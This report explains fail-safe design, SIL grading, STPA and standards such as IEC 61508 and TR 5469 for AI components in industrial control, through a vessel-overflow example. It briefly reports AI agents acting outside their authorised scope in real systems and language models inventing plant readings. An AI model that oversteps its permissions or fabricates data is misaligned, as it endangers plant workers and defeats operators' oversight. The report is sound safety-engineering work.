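# Fail-safe design and change control for AI components in industrial control systems

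## How industrial control systems keep a plant safe, and where AI enters them

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes: the sensors, controllers, valves and motors of a refinery, a waterworks or a power grid. Because OT acts on pressure, heat and moving machinery, a fault in it can injure people, so plants have long installed separate devices alongside their control equipment solely to prevent accidents. Many plants are now adding components built on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such a component can produce a wrong output even when it is running exactly as built. Fail-safe design arranges the plant so that a fault leaves it in a harmless condition. Change control is the procedure for reviewing and recording an alteration before anyone makes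 it.

In a simple example, liquid flows through a valve into a vessel with a cross-section of 2 m², then out to the next stage of the plant. An AI optimiser, trained on the plant's past data, sets the inflow. The operating ceiling is a level of 3.6 m. At 3.8 m a separate safety system trips, shutting off the inflow regardless of the optimiser's setting, and at 4.0 m the vessel overflows. With flows in cubic metres a minute, the level rises at (inflow − outflow) / 2 metres a minute. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.2 m³ a minute, the level rises by 0.1 m a minute. It then takes two minutes to rise from the ceiling to the trip level and, if the trip fails, two more to overflow.

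### One control cycle

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the rugged industrial computer that reads the sensors and commands the valve in a repeating loop. Lundteigen (2026), in *Hardware and Software Logic*, a Norwegian course text, divides the loop into three steps. First, the PLC copies its inputs into a reserved area of memory so that the values don't change while the program uses them. For the vessel, these might be a level of 3.1 m and an inflow of 1.1 m³ a minute. Second, the program runs in a fixed order. A flow controller compares the measured 1.1 with its setpoint (the target value, say 1.2) and calculates that the valve should open a little further. Third, the PLC writes the result to its outputs, which moves the valve, and holds them constant until the next round. Engineers have to configure the program so that the time for one round, called the cycle time, is short enough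 for the process.

The optimiser supplied the setpoint of 1.2. The basic cycle doesn't test whether a setpoint is sensible, so unless an engineer has added a check, the PLC adjusts the valve to reach 12 just as it would to reach 1.2. If the optimiser stops sending setpoints, the last one normally stays in memory and the controller keeps using it.

Large continuous plants often use a distributed control system (DCS) instead, in which many controllers each run one part of the process at their own fixed interval. Each controller repeats the same steps of reading, computing and writing.

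### The levels above the controller

Engineers usually describe the rest of the plant's computing with the Purdue model, which arranges it in levels from the physical equipment up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

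| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI in CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping to a known safe state |
| 2 | Operator screens, DCS, and the supervisory systems (SCADA) that oversee a line or unit | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
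| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow optimisation with agents and language models; joint analysis of OT and office data |

Predictive models typically operate at Levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs) mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

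CISA encourages designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system has no standing access back into it. This suits a model that only advises, but it cannot fully suit the vessel's optimiser, whose setpoint must travel down to Level 1 to take effect. A bad setpoint can reach the plant by the same path. CISA also warns that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of OT, which matters more once the AI takes an active part in control.

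### The order of protection

A plant's controller is only one of its layers of protection. The process industry draws these layers as an onion, and *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the order in which they act. The innermost layer is the design of the process itself, for instance an inlet pipe too narrow to fill the vessel quickly. The next is the basic process control system, which runs the plant in normal operation and should keep the level below 3.6 m without anyone's help.

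If normal control fails to hold the liquid level in a vessel, an alarm sounds at 3.6 m, and an operator has a short time to cut the inflow by hand. If the level keeps rising, the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips at 3.8 m. An SIS is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Instrument engineers label the alarm threshold H and the trip threshold HH. If the trip also fails, liquid overflows the vessel at 4.0 m and a containment wall catches it. The wall is passive protection, which means it needs no signal or power. A pressure vessel would have a mechanical relief valve after the SIS, and an oil platform would add gas detection and an emergency shutdown of the whole facility.

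The protection layers work only to the extent that they fail independently. Lundteigen notes that operators responding to an alarm often depend on the control system's displays and commands, so the alarm layer is not fully independent of the control layer. The safety instrumented system (SIS) therefore has its own sensor, logic and valve.

Engineers also give ordinary control little credit when they estimate how much protection a plant has. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the usual method, in which they multiply the frequency of a triggering event by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. They may credit the control system with a factor of ten at most, and with nothing if it caused the event. Presumably, then, if the optimiser's setpoint causes the vessel to overfill, they can count only the outer layers as protection.

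### Safe states, and a valve that shuts itself

A safe state is a condition of the plant in which a given hazard cannot develop. For overflow, it is a vessel with its inlet shut. But shutting the inlet can create another hazard in the same plant, such as a downstream pump running dry and overheating. Shutting equipment off is often the right choice, but someone still has to choose the safe state for each hazard. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility shuts down, while some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction has finished, because stopping halfway could let it run away. A nuclear plant keeps its cooling water moving.

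Fail-safe means that a fault takes the plant to its safe state, and the hardware for this can be very simple. In the vessel's shutdown valve, a spring pushes towards closed and compressed air pushes towards open. A solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve, lets the air in only while current flows. That current passes through a relay contact that stays open unless the safety controller energises the relay. If the power or air supply fails, or a signal wire breaks, the spring shuts the valve without any software having to detect the fault.

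Whether the valve closes when the controller fails depends on the wiring as well as the spring. Lundteigen compares the first circuit with a second that has the same kind of valve but a relay contact that rests closed, so the controller has to send a signal to interrupt the current. If the controller stops working, the contact stays closed and current still reaches the solenoid, so the valve stays open despite the spring. A designer may prefer this arrangement where an accidental closure would be more dangerous than a valve left open.

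Fail-safe equipment reduces production because its springs and relays also stop the plant when a power supply fails briefly and nothing else is wrong. A limit that matters more for AI is that the equipment responds only to a loss of current, air or signal. If a vessel can take 1.2 m³ a minute and the setpoint is 2.5, every wire stays live and the control valve opens as commanded. Fail-safe hardware protects the vessel from that setpoint only if something else first detects the rising level and cuts the current.

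Some functions cannot stop, so a fail-operational design keeps them running through a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. Worked answers to an exercise from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give fly-by-wire aircraft as the example, since many can hardly fly without their automatic systems. The answers distinguish a red traffic light from the spring-closed valve, because stopping the traffic is safe but the lamp needs power to do it.

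### Random failure, systematic failure and the SIL tables

Random failures occur when hardware breaks down, such as when a relay contact welds shut or the electronics in a transmitter give out. Engineers can't predict when a given unit will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate over many units. Systematic failures are caused by faults in the specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. A second transmitter protects well against random failure, but a second copy of a program gives almost no protection against systematic failure, because both copies contain the same fault and meet the same conditions. A trained model's errors are mostly systematic. Given the same inputs, every copy of the optimiser will produce the same bad setpoint, unless its makers have built in randomness, as they usually do with LLMs.

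Engineers had a similar worry long before machine learning. Lundteigen recounts that when PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many safety specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Relay logic was transparent, but a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it, and later modifications could introduce new ones. The industry responded with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, first published in 1998.

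That standard grades each safety function, such as "shut the inlet at 3.8 m", by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The grade applies to that function, not to the whole system that performs it. The measure used depends on how often the function faces a demand, an event that requires it to act. For a low-demand function, which faces roughly one demand a year or fewer, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a function that acts more often, or continuously as part of normal running, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

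| Level | Low demand: PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

Each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below it. A trip with a PFD of 0.005 falls in SIL 2 and may fail once in 200 demands, so if the vessel reached 3.8 m once a year, it would overflow about once in 200 years. At the weakest SIL 1 level in the right-hand column, a function fails dangerously about once in eleven years of running. Process plants often need only SIL 1 and SIL 2 because they have several layers of protection, but railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it has no such layers behind it.

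The demand rate depends on how well the plant is run. An optimiser that pushed the level to 3.8 m every month would move the trip from the left-hand column to the right-hand one, and the original calculation would no longer apply. Lundteigen also points out that the figures do not cover every type of failure, which is one reason each SIL also comes with rules for hardware architecture, software, tools and working procedures.

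### Advisory, supervisory and direct AI

How much harm a bad model output can do depends on what stands between the model and the valve. Advisory AI recommends a setpoint to a person. For example, a screen shows 1.2 m³ a minute, and the operator decides whether to enter it. Supervisory AI writes the setpoint to a conventional controller itself, as the vessel's optimiser does. Direct AI replaces the flow controller and commands the actuator by sending the valve a position, so it must also keep up with the control cycle.

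In their slides *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) use a similar scale from European aviation. It measures how much of the work a person keeps, from assistance through collaboration to autonomous operation. For plant safety, asking which conventional equipment remains in the control path is probably more useful, since a person supervising an AI that controls the process directly may have no time to intervene. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside a safety function itself only "in rare cases".

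Advisory uses are the easiest to find. CISA reported in 2025 that operational technology (OT) vendors were building models into operator-facing products, for example to predict a grid's frequency. The IEEE Computer Society describes an agent that recommends scheduling maintenance by machine cycles instead of the calendar, leaving an operator to review the evidence and decide.

The public record on supervisory AI is thinner. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that factories, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company, and presumably sees many plants, but he names none and does not say whether the AI writes setpoints or moves equipment. The closest example of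 direct AI in CISA's account is the small pre-trained model that some modern PLCs run to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. CISA does not say whether the model's output reaches an actuator or only classifies sensor readings.

Surveys report high adoption of industrial AI as a whole. The *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) comes from Cisco, which sells the networks that such systems run on. It drew on more than 1,000 respondents in 19 countries and published results for firms with revenues above $100 million. It put 41% at broad deployment across several sites and 20% at mature deployment, and combined the two to report that 61% are deploying AI at scale. A further 25% had early deployments, and 14% were exploring or piloting. These four stages add up to 100%, so the figures leave out firms with no interest in AI. The uses range from quality inspection and logistics to robotics,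 so the figures count a camera that rejects scratched parts as well as a model that sets a flow rate.

A narrower survey shows that adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Both figures are for network defence rather than process control.

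Neither survey counts advisory, supervisory and direct AI separately, so any ranking of how common they are is an inference. Most of the plant-level uses in CISA's list end in an alert or a recommendation, which suggests that advisory AI is the most common and direct AI the rarest. It is less clear how long this will last. Cisco argues that scaling industrial AI requires moving from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisions, while CISA advises owners to limit how far AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop. Lee says that boards and investors are pressing for adoption and that the time for testing and validation is shrinking.

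## How an AI malfunction becomes an unsafe state

Fail-safe wiring works because a hardware fault usually changes the signal in a detectable way. Many level transmitters report the level as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the transmitter covers 0 to 4 m, an empty vessel gives 4 milliamps and a level of 3.1 m gives 16.4. A broken wire carries no current, which no level can produce, so the PLC can recognise the fault and take the plant to its safe state.

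An optimiser's inflow setpoint does not show on its own whether it is safe. If 1.2 m³ a minute is leaving the vessel, a setpoint of 1.2 holds the level steady, while 1.6 raises it from 3.1 m to the 3.8 m trip in three and a half minutes. A simple range check would catch a setpoint of 12, but whether 1.6 is safe depends on the level and the outflow at that moment.

Conventional software can fail in the same way. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The legs produced false signals as they deployed, and the software cut the engines 40 m above the surface. The engineers knew the sensors could behave this way but had left it out of the software requirements. A trained model has no written requirement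 for each situation, so a comparable fault is harder to find beforehand and to correct afterwards. CISA warns that AI's lack of explainability can lengthen recovery.

### Biased and frozen sensors

Suppose the optimiser's target level is 3.4 m and its transmitter reads 0.4 m low. It fills the vessel to a true level of 3.8 m, where the safety system's own sensor triggers a trip. If the operator's alarm uses the faulty transmitter, it gives no warning, because it is set to sound at a reading of 3.6 m, which now corresponds to a true level of 4.0 m, where the vessel overflows.

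A frozen transmitter keeps sending the same plausible value. If it sticks at 3.1 m while inflow exceeds outflow by 0.2 m³ a minute, the true level reaches the trip level in seven minutes. It may get there sooner if an optimiser is set to raise the level, because the reading stays the same and the optimiser may increase the inflow again.

A conventional level controller with the same transmitter would make both mistakes. A learned controller's response is also less certain, because one false reading can create a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the example of a joint sensor that acquires a constant offset after a hard impact. Once that offset takes the controller outside its training conditions, nothing constrains its behaviour.

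The damage can also appear far from the sensor. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low, so the conventional pressure controller wrongly closes the hydrogen vent. Without intervention, the plant shuts down just over three hours later because of a high liquid level at the bottom of the column.

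Detecting a fault can be easier than identifying it. In a separate test, a statistical monitor flagged the biased pressure sensor within a minute, because the sensor's reading no longer fitted the other measurements. But a biased sensor and a restricted vent have similar early symptoms, and Vyas and Mercangöz found that their diagnostic tools sometimes confused the two.

### Conditions outside the training data

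An optimiser can send a wrong setpoint even when every sensor is accurate, because the plant has moved outside the conditions in its training data. Suppose the next stage of the plant has always drawn between 1.0 and 1.4 m³ a minute, and a blocked filter cuts that to 0.6. The optimiser has no example of this and keeps sending 1.2. The level rises by 0.3 m a minute, from 3.1 m to the trip level in two minutes and twenty seconds. A plant can also move away from the training conditions slowly, as equipment wears or feedstock changes, so owners monitor for drift.

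*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) measures how much worse a learned controller for a nuclear reactor that adjusts its power to follow demand becomes in unfamiliar conditions. Its neural networks imitate a conventional controller that repeatedly computes the best next moves from a model of the reactor. One test compared the size of safety-margin violations under power demands so aggressive that even the conventional controller had to exceed the margins. On demands like those in the training data, a baseline network's violations were 1.44 times as large as the conventional controller's. On unfamiliar demands, they were 24 times as large, give or take 12, and the other networks' ratios were lower, down to about 10. Adding a safety layer to the networks brought the ratio back to roughly 1.

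Training a controller to respect a limit does not guarantee that it will. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) tests a controller trained to meet a safety constraint on average over the training data. When the test data differed from the training data, this controller broke the constraint, and under the strictest settings it did so more often than a plain machine-learning controller. The paper's own design comes with a proof that it always meets the constraint, and it never broke the constraint in the tests.

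### An optimiser that exploits errors in its model

An optimiser can also choose a setpoint that takes the plant outside familiar conditions. Suppose it uses a learned model of the vessel to find the inflow with the highest throughput. In the plant's records, outflow has always kept pace with inflow up to 1.4 m³ a minute, and the model extends that pattern to higher flows, but the outlet pipe can pass no more than 1.4 m³ a minute. The optimiser sets the inflow to 1.8 m³ a minute, for which the model predicts a steady level, and the real level rises by 0.2 m a minute.

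The optimiser's search makes such errors more likely to matter. A model will overrate some untried setpoints and underrate others. Because the optimiser looks for the highest predicted score, it favours the overrated ones, so a model that is accurate on average can still yield bad setpoints. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on learning to start up chemical processes from past data, identifies the underlying difficulty as estimating the value of actions missing from that data. Plant records are likely to contain little data from near the operating limits, since operators avoid running there.

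### Late commands and competing controllers

A correct setpoint becomes wrong if the plant changes before a new one arrives. For example, the optimiser may calculate a setpoint of 1.4 when the outflow is 1.4. If its network link then fails and the outflow drops to 1.0, the PLC keeps using 1.4 and the level rises by 0.2 m a minute. Slow calculation or transmission has the same effect for a shorter time, and CISA notes that cloud hosting can add transmission delay.

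The language-model agents that Vyas and Mercangöz tested took between 8 and 405 seconds on average to reach a decision, depending on the model and how the system checked its proposals. In 405 seconds, a level rising by 0.1 m a minute climbs 0.68 m, which is more than the 0.4 m between the vessel's operating ceiling and overflow.

Other controllers also respond to the optimiser's commands. When the vessel's level rises, more cold liquid flows into the next stage, whose temperature controller may respond by cutting the outflow. The level then rises further, so the optimiser reduces the inflow. The next stage warms up, its controller reopens the outflow, the level falls, and the optimiser raises the inflow again. Each controller responds appropriately to its own measurement, but unfavourable delays can make the swings grow until one reaches a trip point.

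Something similar happened in the acetone simulation when the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. An agent that could act every five minutes kept cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column and drained the reflux drum, the tank that collects condensed liquid from the top of the column. The plant tripped about 50 minutes after the original fault ended.

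### False statements by language models

A language model with no connection to the controls can still harm the plant if an operator acts on its output. An operator might ask an assistant how to restart the vessel after maintenance and receive a plausible procedure that omits opening the outlet valve. With the outlet shut and an inflow of 1.2 m³ a minute, the level rises by 0.6 m a minute and goes from 3.1 m to the trip in 70 seconds. The assistant might also give the current level as 3.1 m when its query to the plant database returned nothing. An invented reading looks the same as a real one, and an operator who has come to rely on the assistant may not check it.

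CISA counts fabricated data among the reasons why language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### Language-model agents in a faulty plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran the largest of these tests, in which agents tried to keep the simulated acetone plant running through 20 fault scenarios. The faults included stopped pumps, stuck actuators, leaks and the biased pressure sensor, alone or in combination. The plant had eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. An agent could adjust setpoints within permitted ranges, change throughput, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but it could not bypass a trip.

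The experiment covered four models and five ways of checking their proposals, in 500 runs. Without any agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops for three of the five methods: checking only whether the plant could execute the command, using a second call to the same model as a judge, and applying fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure.

| Agent | No check | Model as judge | Fixed rules |
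|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, able to act every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, acting on new events | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, acting on new events | 13 | 15 | 7 |

Even unchecked agents prevented many stops, often by starting a standby pump. The comparison overstates their benefit, though, because it was made against a plant where nobody responded to the fault, and a trained operator would also start the pump. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The simulation paused while an agent computed its answer, so commands could not arrive late. The safety functions read the plant's true state, so sensor faults could not affect them. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better.

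In one scenario, the reflux drum was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The conventional controller responded by withdrawing more liquid, and the plant tripped 13 minutes after the leak began. Without the agent, it would have tripped after 36 minutes. The new setpoint was within the permitted range, and all the equipment followed its commands correctly.

More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a smaller set of repeated trials, Vyas and Mercangöz gave two models details of the control loops, an operating manual and descriptions of the process. In several trials, both models still proposed pumping more liquid out of a draining drum. In the four scenarios with a failed condenser, none of the single permitted actions the researchers evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits. In such cases, an agent should call for help or let the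 plant shut down.

Results from simpler equipment are more favourable. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) had language models set the power of two heaters to hold a temperature while faults affected the heaters unequally. In structured tests, the models performed nearly as well as PID control, the standard method in industry. A two-heater rig has few of the interactions that caused trouble in the acetone plant, so this result is probably weak evidence of how the models would perform on a full process.

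### Deriving constraints with STPA

Lowering a drum's level setpoint is a routine command, and it became dangerous only because the drum was leaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out, is designed to find such cases before they occur. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they receive. Next they look for unsafe control actions, and finally work backwards to their causes.

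A control action is unsafe if it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context matters because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. For the vessel, the command is the inflow setpoint that the optimiser sends to the flow controller, and the main hazard is overflow. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. Analysts turn each case they find into a constraint on the controller that rules it out.

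| Type | Unsafe inflow command | Constraint on the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The outflow drops from 1.2 to 0.6 m³ a minute and the optimiser sends no lower setpoint | Must send a setpoint no higher than the new outflow within 30 seconds of the drop |
| Wrongly given | The optimiser sends a setpoint above the outflow while the level is at or above 3.6 m | Must not send a setpoint above the outflow while the level is at or above 3.6 m |
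| Wrong time or order | During start-up, the optimiser sends the running setpoint before the outlet valve has opened | Must not send the running setpoint until a position switch confirms that the outlet valve is open |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | After raising the inflow to refill the vessel, the optimiser keeps it above the outflow once the level has reached 3.4 m | Must bring the setpoint down to the outflow by the time the level reaches 3.4 m |

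The 30 seconds comes from the vessel's dimensions. If the level is at 3.4 m and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.6 m³ a minute, the level takes 40 seconds to reach the 3.6 m ceiling. A different hazard would produce further entries. For example, if the optimiser ended a refill too soon, the vessel might empty and the downstream pump run dry.

The table shows true levels. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because the controller's record of the plant may be wrong. An optimiser whose transmitter reads 0.4 m low can satisfy all four constraints on its own readings and still overfill the vessel. The search for causes therefore covers feedback that is false, late, missing or misinterpreted, as well as flaws in the control algorithm. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also lists conflicting commands from another controller. Analysts also have to consider correct commands that never took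 effect, for example because a valve stuck.

Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safety system should catch it, because the safety system may fail too.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but people still have to think of the contexts. With a trained model, the dangerous context may be one nobody has imagined. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, because the usual steps assume engineered components and these controllers' behaviour emerges from training. STPA also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so it cannot show that a function meets a SIL.

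Writing down a constraint also does not make the optimiser stay within it. The water-system controller broke a limit that was part of its training, and written instructions to a language model are no more reliable. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope in other organisations' real systems. Something other than the optimiser therefore has to enforce the vessel's four constraints.

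## What safety standards and law say about software that can behave unexpectedly

Engineers need good reason to trust whatever enforces the vessel's four constraints. For process plants, the rules for justifying that trust come mainly from IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the latter of which adapts the former for plant owners and the integrators who build their systems. Both standards were written for programs whose intended behaviour a person specifies before coding begins. Regulators and lawmakers have since begun to address software that has no such specification.

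### How engineers come to trust a program under IEC 61508

Software faults are systematic, so a failure rate for the vessel's trip program would mostly reflect how often the conditions that trigger a fault arise. IEC 61508 therefore requires no failure rate for software. A trip's PFD covers random hardware failures. For the program, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. Engineers can also try to infer reliability from a very large number of tests, but *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls statistical evaluation of safety software controversial.

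Lundteigen describes the usual steps. For the vessel, the team first specifies that the inlet must shut when the level reaches 3.8 m. Designers then record which input channel carries the level signal, which controller runs the logic and which output channel drives the valve. Programmers write the code or assemble it from certified blocks. Testers then go through the same stages in reverse, from single modules to the whole program, and compare each result with what the team specified at that stage.

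How strongly the standard recommends a method depends on the SIL. For newly written code, it highly recommends a strongly typed language at every level, meaning one whose compiler catches mistakes such as using a level reading where a switch position belongs. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it also highly recommends systematic checks for error-prone constructions. Manufacturers build such rules into their products. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB safety controller, for which programmers may use flow-chart programs only up to SIL 2 and may not use loops in text-based safety programs. The editor will not load a program that breaks certain rules.

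An independent assessor then checks whether the team chose suitable methods and applied them. IEC 61511 requires this review before start-up and at intervals during operation.

All these methods are meant to give the software certain properties. Lundteigen picks out four of these properties from the standard that are hard to achieve with AI. The table shows how they apply to the vessel.

| Property | Conventional trip program | Trained optimiser |
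|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | One written rule: shut the inlet at 3.8 m | Past plant data take the place of a specification, and they contain no blocked filter |
| Freedom from design faults | A reviewer can check every line | A reviewer can check the code that runs the network, but cannot find a fault by reading its learned numbers |
| Simplicity and understandability | One comparison and one output | Many learned numbers that have no separate meaning |
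| Predictable behaviour | The response to every level is known in advance | Nobody knows the response to an untried combination of inputs until the optimiser produces it |

An optimiser whose learned numbers stay fixed is as repeatable as the trip program, but engineers have no way to work out its output beforehand for situations they have not tried. Lundteigen also sees a possible benefit, since training might cover more situations than the designers of a conventional function considered, though this is difficult to show.

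### What "not recommended" means

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques. According to an engineer's blog post, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at every higher level. The post treats this as guidance on AI in general. Lundteigen goes further and concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

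The wording supports a narrower reading. Fault correction is a particular technique in which an AI system helps to forecast faults, correct them and supervise the equipment. Analog Devices quotes the standard's description, in which AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". Diverse channels are parallel channels of different design, so that one fault is unlikely to defeat them all. The description also assumes that developers can derive the AI's rules from the specification and check them against it, which fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than a neural network. A learned model that decided by itself when to shut the vessel's inlet would be a different use of AI, which the entry does not cover.

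The grade is not a prohibition either. Under the standard, developers who use a technique marked "not recommended" should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. A manufacturer that wanted a learned model to reconstruct a faulty level signal inside a SIL 2 trip could make the case, but it would have to persuade an assessor who expects evidence of the four properties in the table. Lundteigen's reading therefore overstates the text, though it may be a fair forecast of how most such cases would end.

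The table applies only to safety-related software. The vessel's optimiser belongs to the ordinary control system, which engineers rely on for little or no protection. IEC 61508 therefore does not prescribe how to build it, as long as the outer layers provide the required protection. However, Lundteigen notes that a control function does fall under functional safety in plants and machines where safety depends on it running continuously, as in railway signalling.

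The older railway software standard, EN 50128, had a slightly stricter version of the same entry, marking AI fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023.

The IEC entry may change because the committee is reviewing it for a future edition. Lundteigen's course text, revised in July 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current.

### TR 5469 and its usage levels

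The most detailed official treatment of AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin points out that this distinction may matter less outside the standards world, because courts and other organisations treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

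TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two scales. One is the usage level, which depends on how the AI relates to the safety function.

| Usage level | Definition in brief | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI in a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A trained model in the SIS decides when to shut the inlet |
| A2 | AI in a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model in the SIS looks for signs that the level transmitter has frozen and reports them |
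| B1 | AI used only in development, with automated decisions by the resulting function possible | A language model writes the trip program, which then runs without AI |
| B2 | AI used only in development, without automated decisions | A model suggests test cases for the trip program and an engineer chooses among them |
| C | AI outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The optimiser sets the inflow and so influences how often the level reaches 3.8 m |
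| D | AI outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model forecasts pump maintenance from exported data |

The optimiser falls at Level C almost by definition, since TR 5469 gives as its example an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Even an optimiser outside the SIS needs safety scrutiny, because the trip can fail and each extra demand is another chance for it to do so. If the optimiser causes a demand every month where engineers expected one a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.005 will let the vessel overflow roughly once in 17 years instead of once in 200.

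### Technology classes and the limits of the scheme

The other scale in TR 5469 is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties that safety requires.

Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing standards. Suppose the optimiser is a formula, with flows in cubic metres a minute and the level in metres:

setpoint = outflow + 0.5 × (3.4 − level)

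At a level of 3.1 m and an outflow of 1.2, the formula gives 1.35. Above 3.4 m, the bracket is negative, so the setpoint is always below the outflow. An engineer can prove this on paper, assuming the readings are accurate, even if a program learned the 0.5 from past data. TR 5469 accepts that people can sometimes analyse and verify learned values afterwards and then treat the model as Class I.

Class II covers AI that existing standards only partly fit, but for which engineers can identify additional methods. A small neural network that receives only the level and the outflow might belong here. Levels from 0 to 4 m in steps of 1 cm and outflows from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.01 give 56,541 combinations, which a computer can test in moments. Engineers would still need to account for what happens between the steps, for instance by proving a limit on how sharply the output can change.

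In Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A large network that reads 200 sensors and the operators' shift notes would probably be in this class. Even if each sensor had only ten possible readings, there would be 10²⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test them all.

Parts of one system can belong to different classes. In TR 5469's example, reviewers can treat a neural network's underlying C++ libraries as Class I, while the deep-learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

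Under TR 5469, existing safety methods suffice for Class I at every usage level and for any class at Level D. Class II needs additional requirements at Levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, TR 5469 records that nobody knew of a suitable set of requirements when it was published. An opaque optimiser at Level C therefore has no recognised set of requirements to meet. Its owner could replace it with a simpler model or separate it thoroughly enough to count as Level D. Separation is difficult for anything that sets the inflow, because even a setpoint within fixed limits can raise the level in the vessel and cause more trips.

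A footnote allows learning during operation only at Level D. At Levels A1 to C, the model may learn only offline, during development, because engineers test one version of a model, and a model that continues to learn gradually becomes a different version.

### Building a case for a Class II model

For Class II, TR 5469 divides the AI into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they need, then the methods to achieve them, then the criteria for accepting the result. They combine this reasoning into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

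Safety work is harder for a trained network than for a conventional program, partly because engineers cannot add and test each safety measure separately. They can add a rule for a blocked filter to a vessel's control program and test that rule by itself, but retraining a network with examples of blocked filters may also change what it does during start-up. Ordinary test design also relies on a program's structure matching the structure of the problem, and a trained network's structure bears little relation to it.

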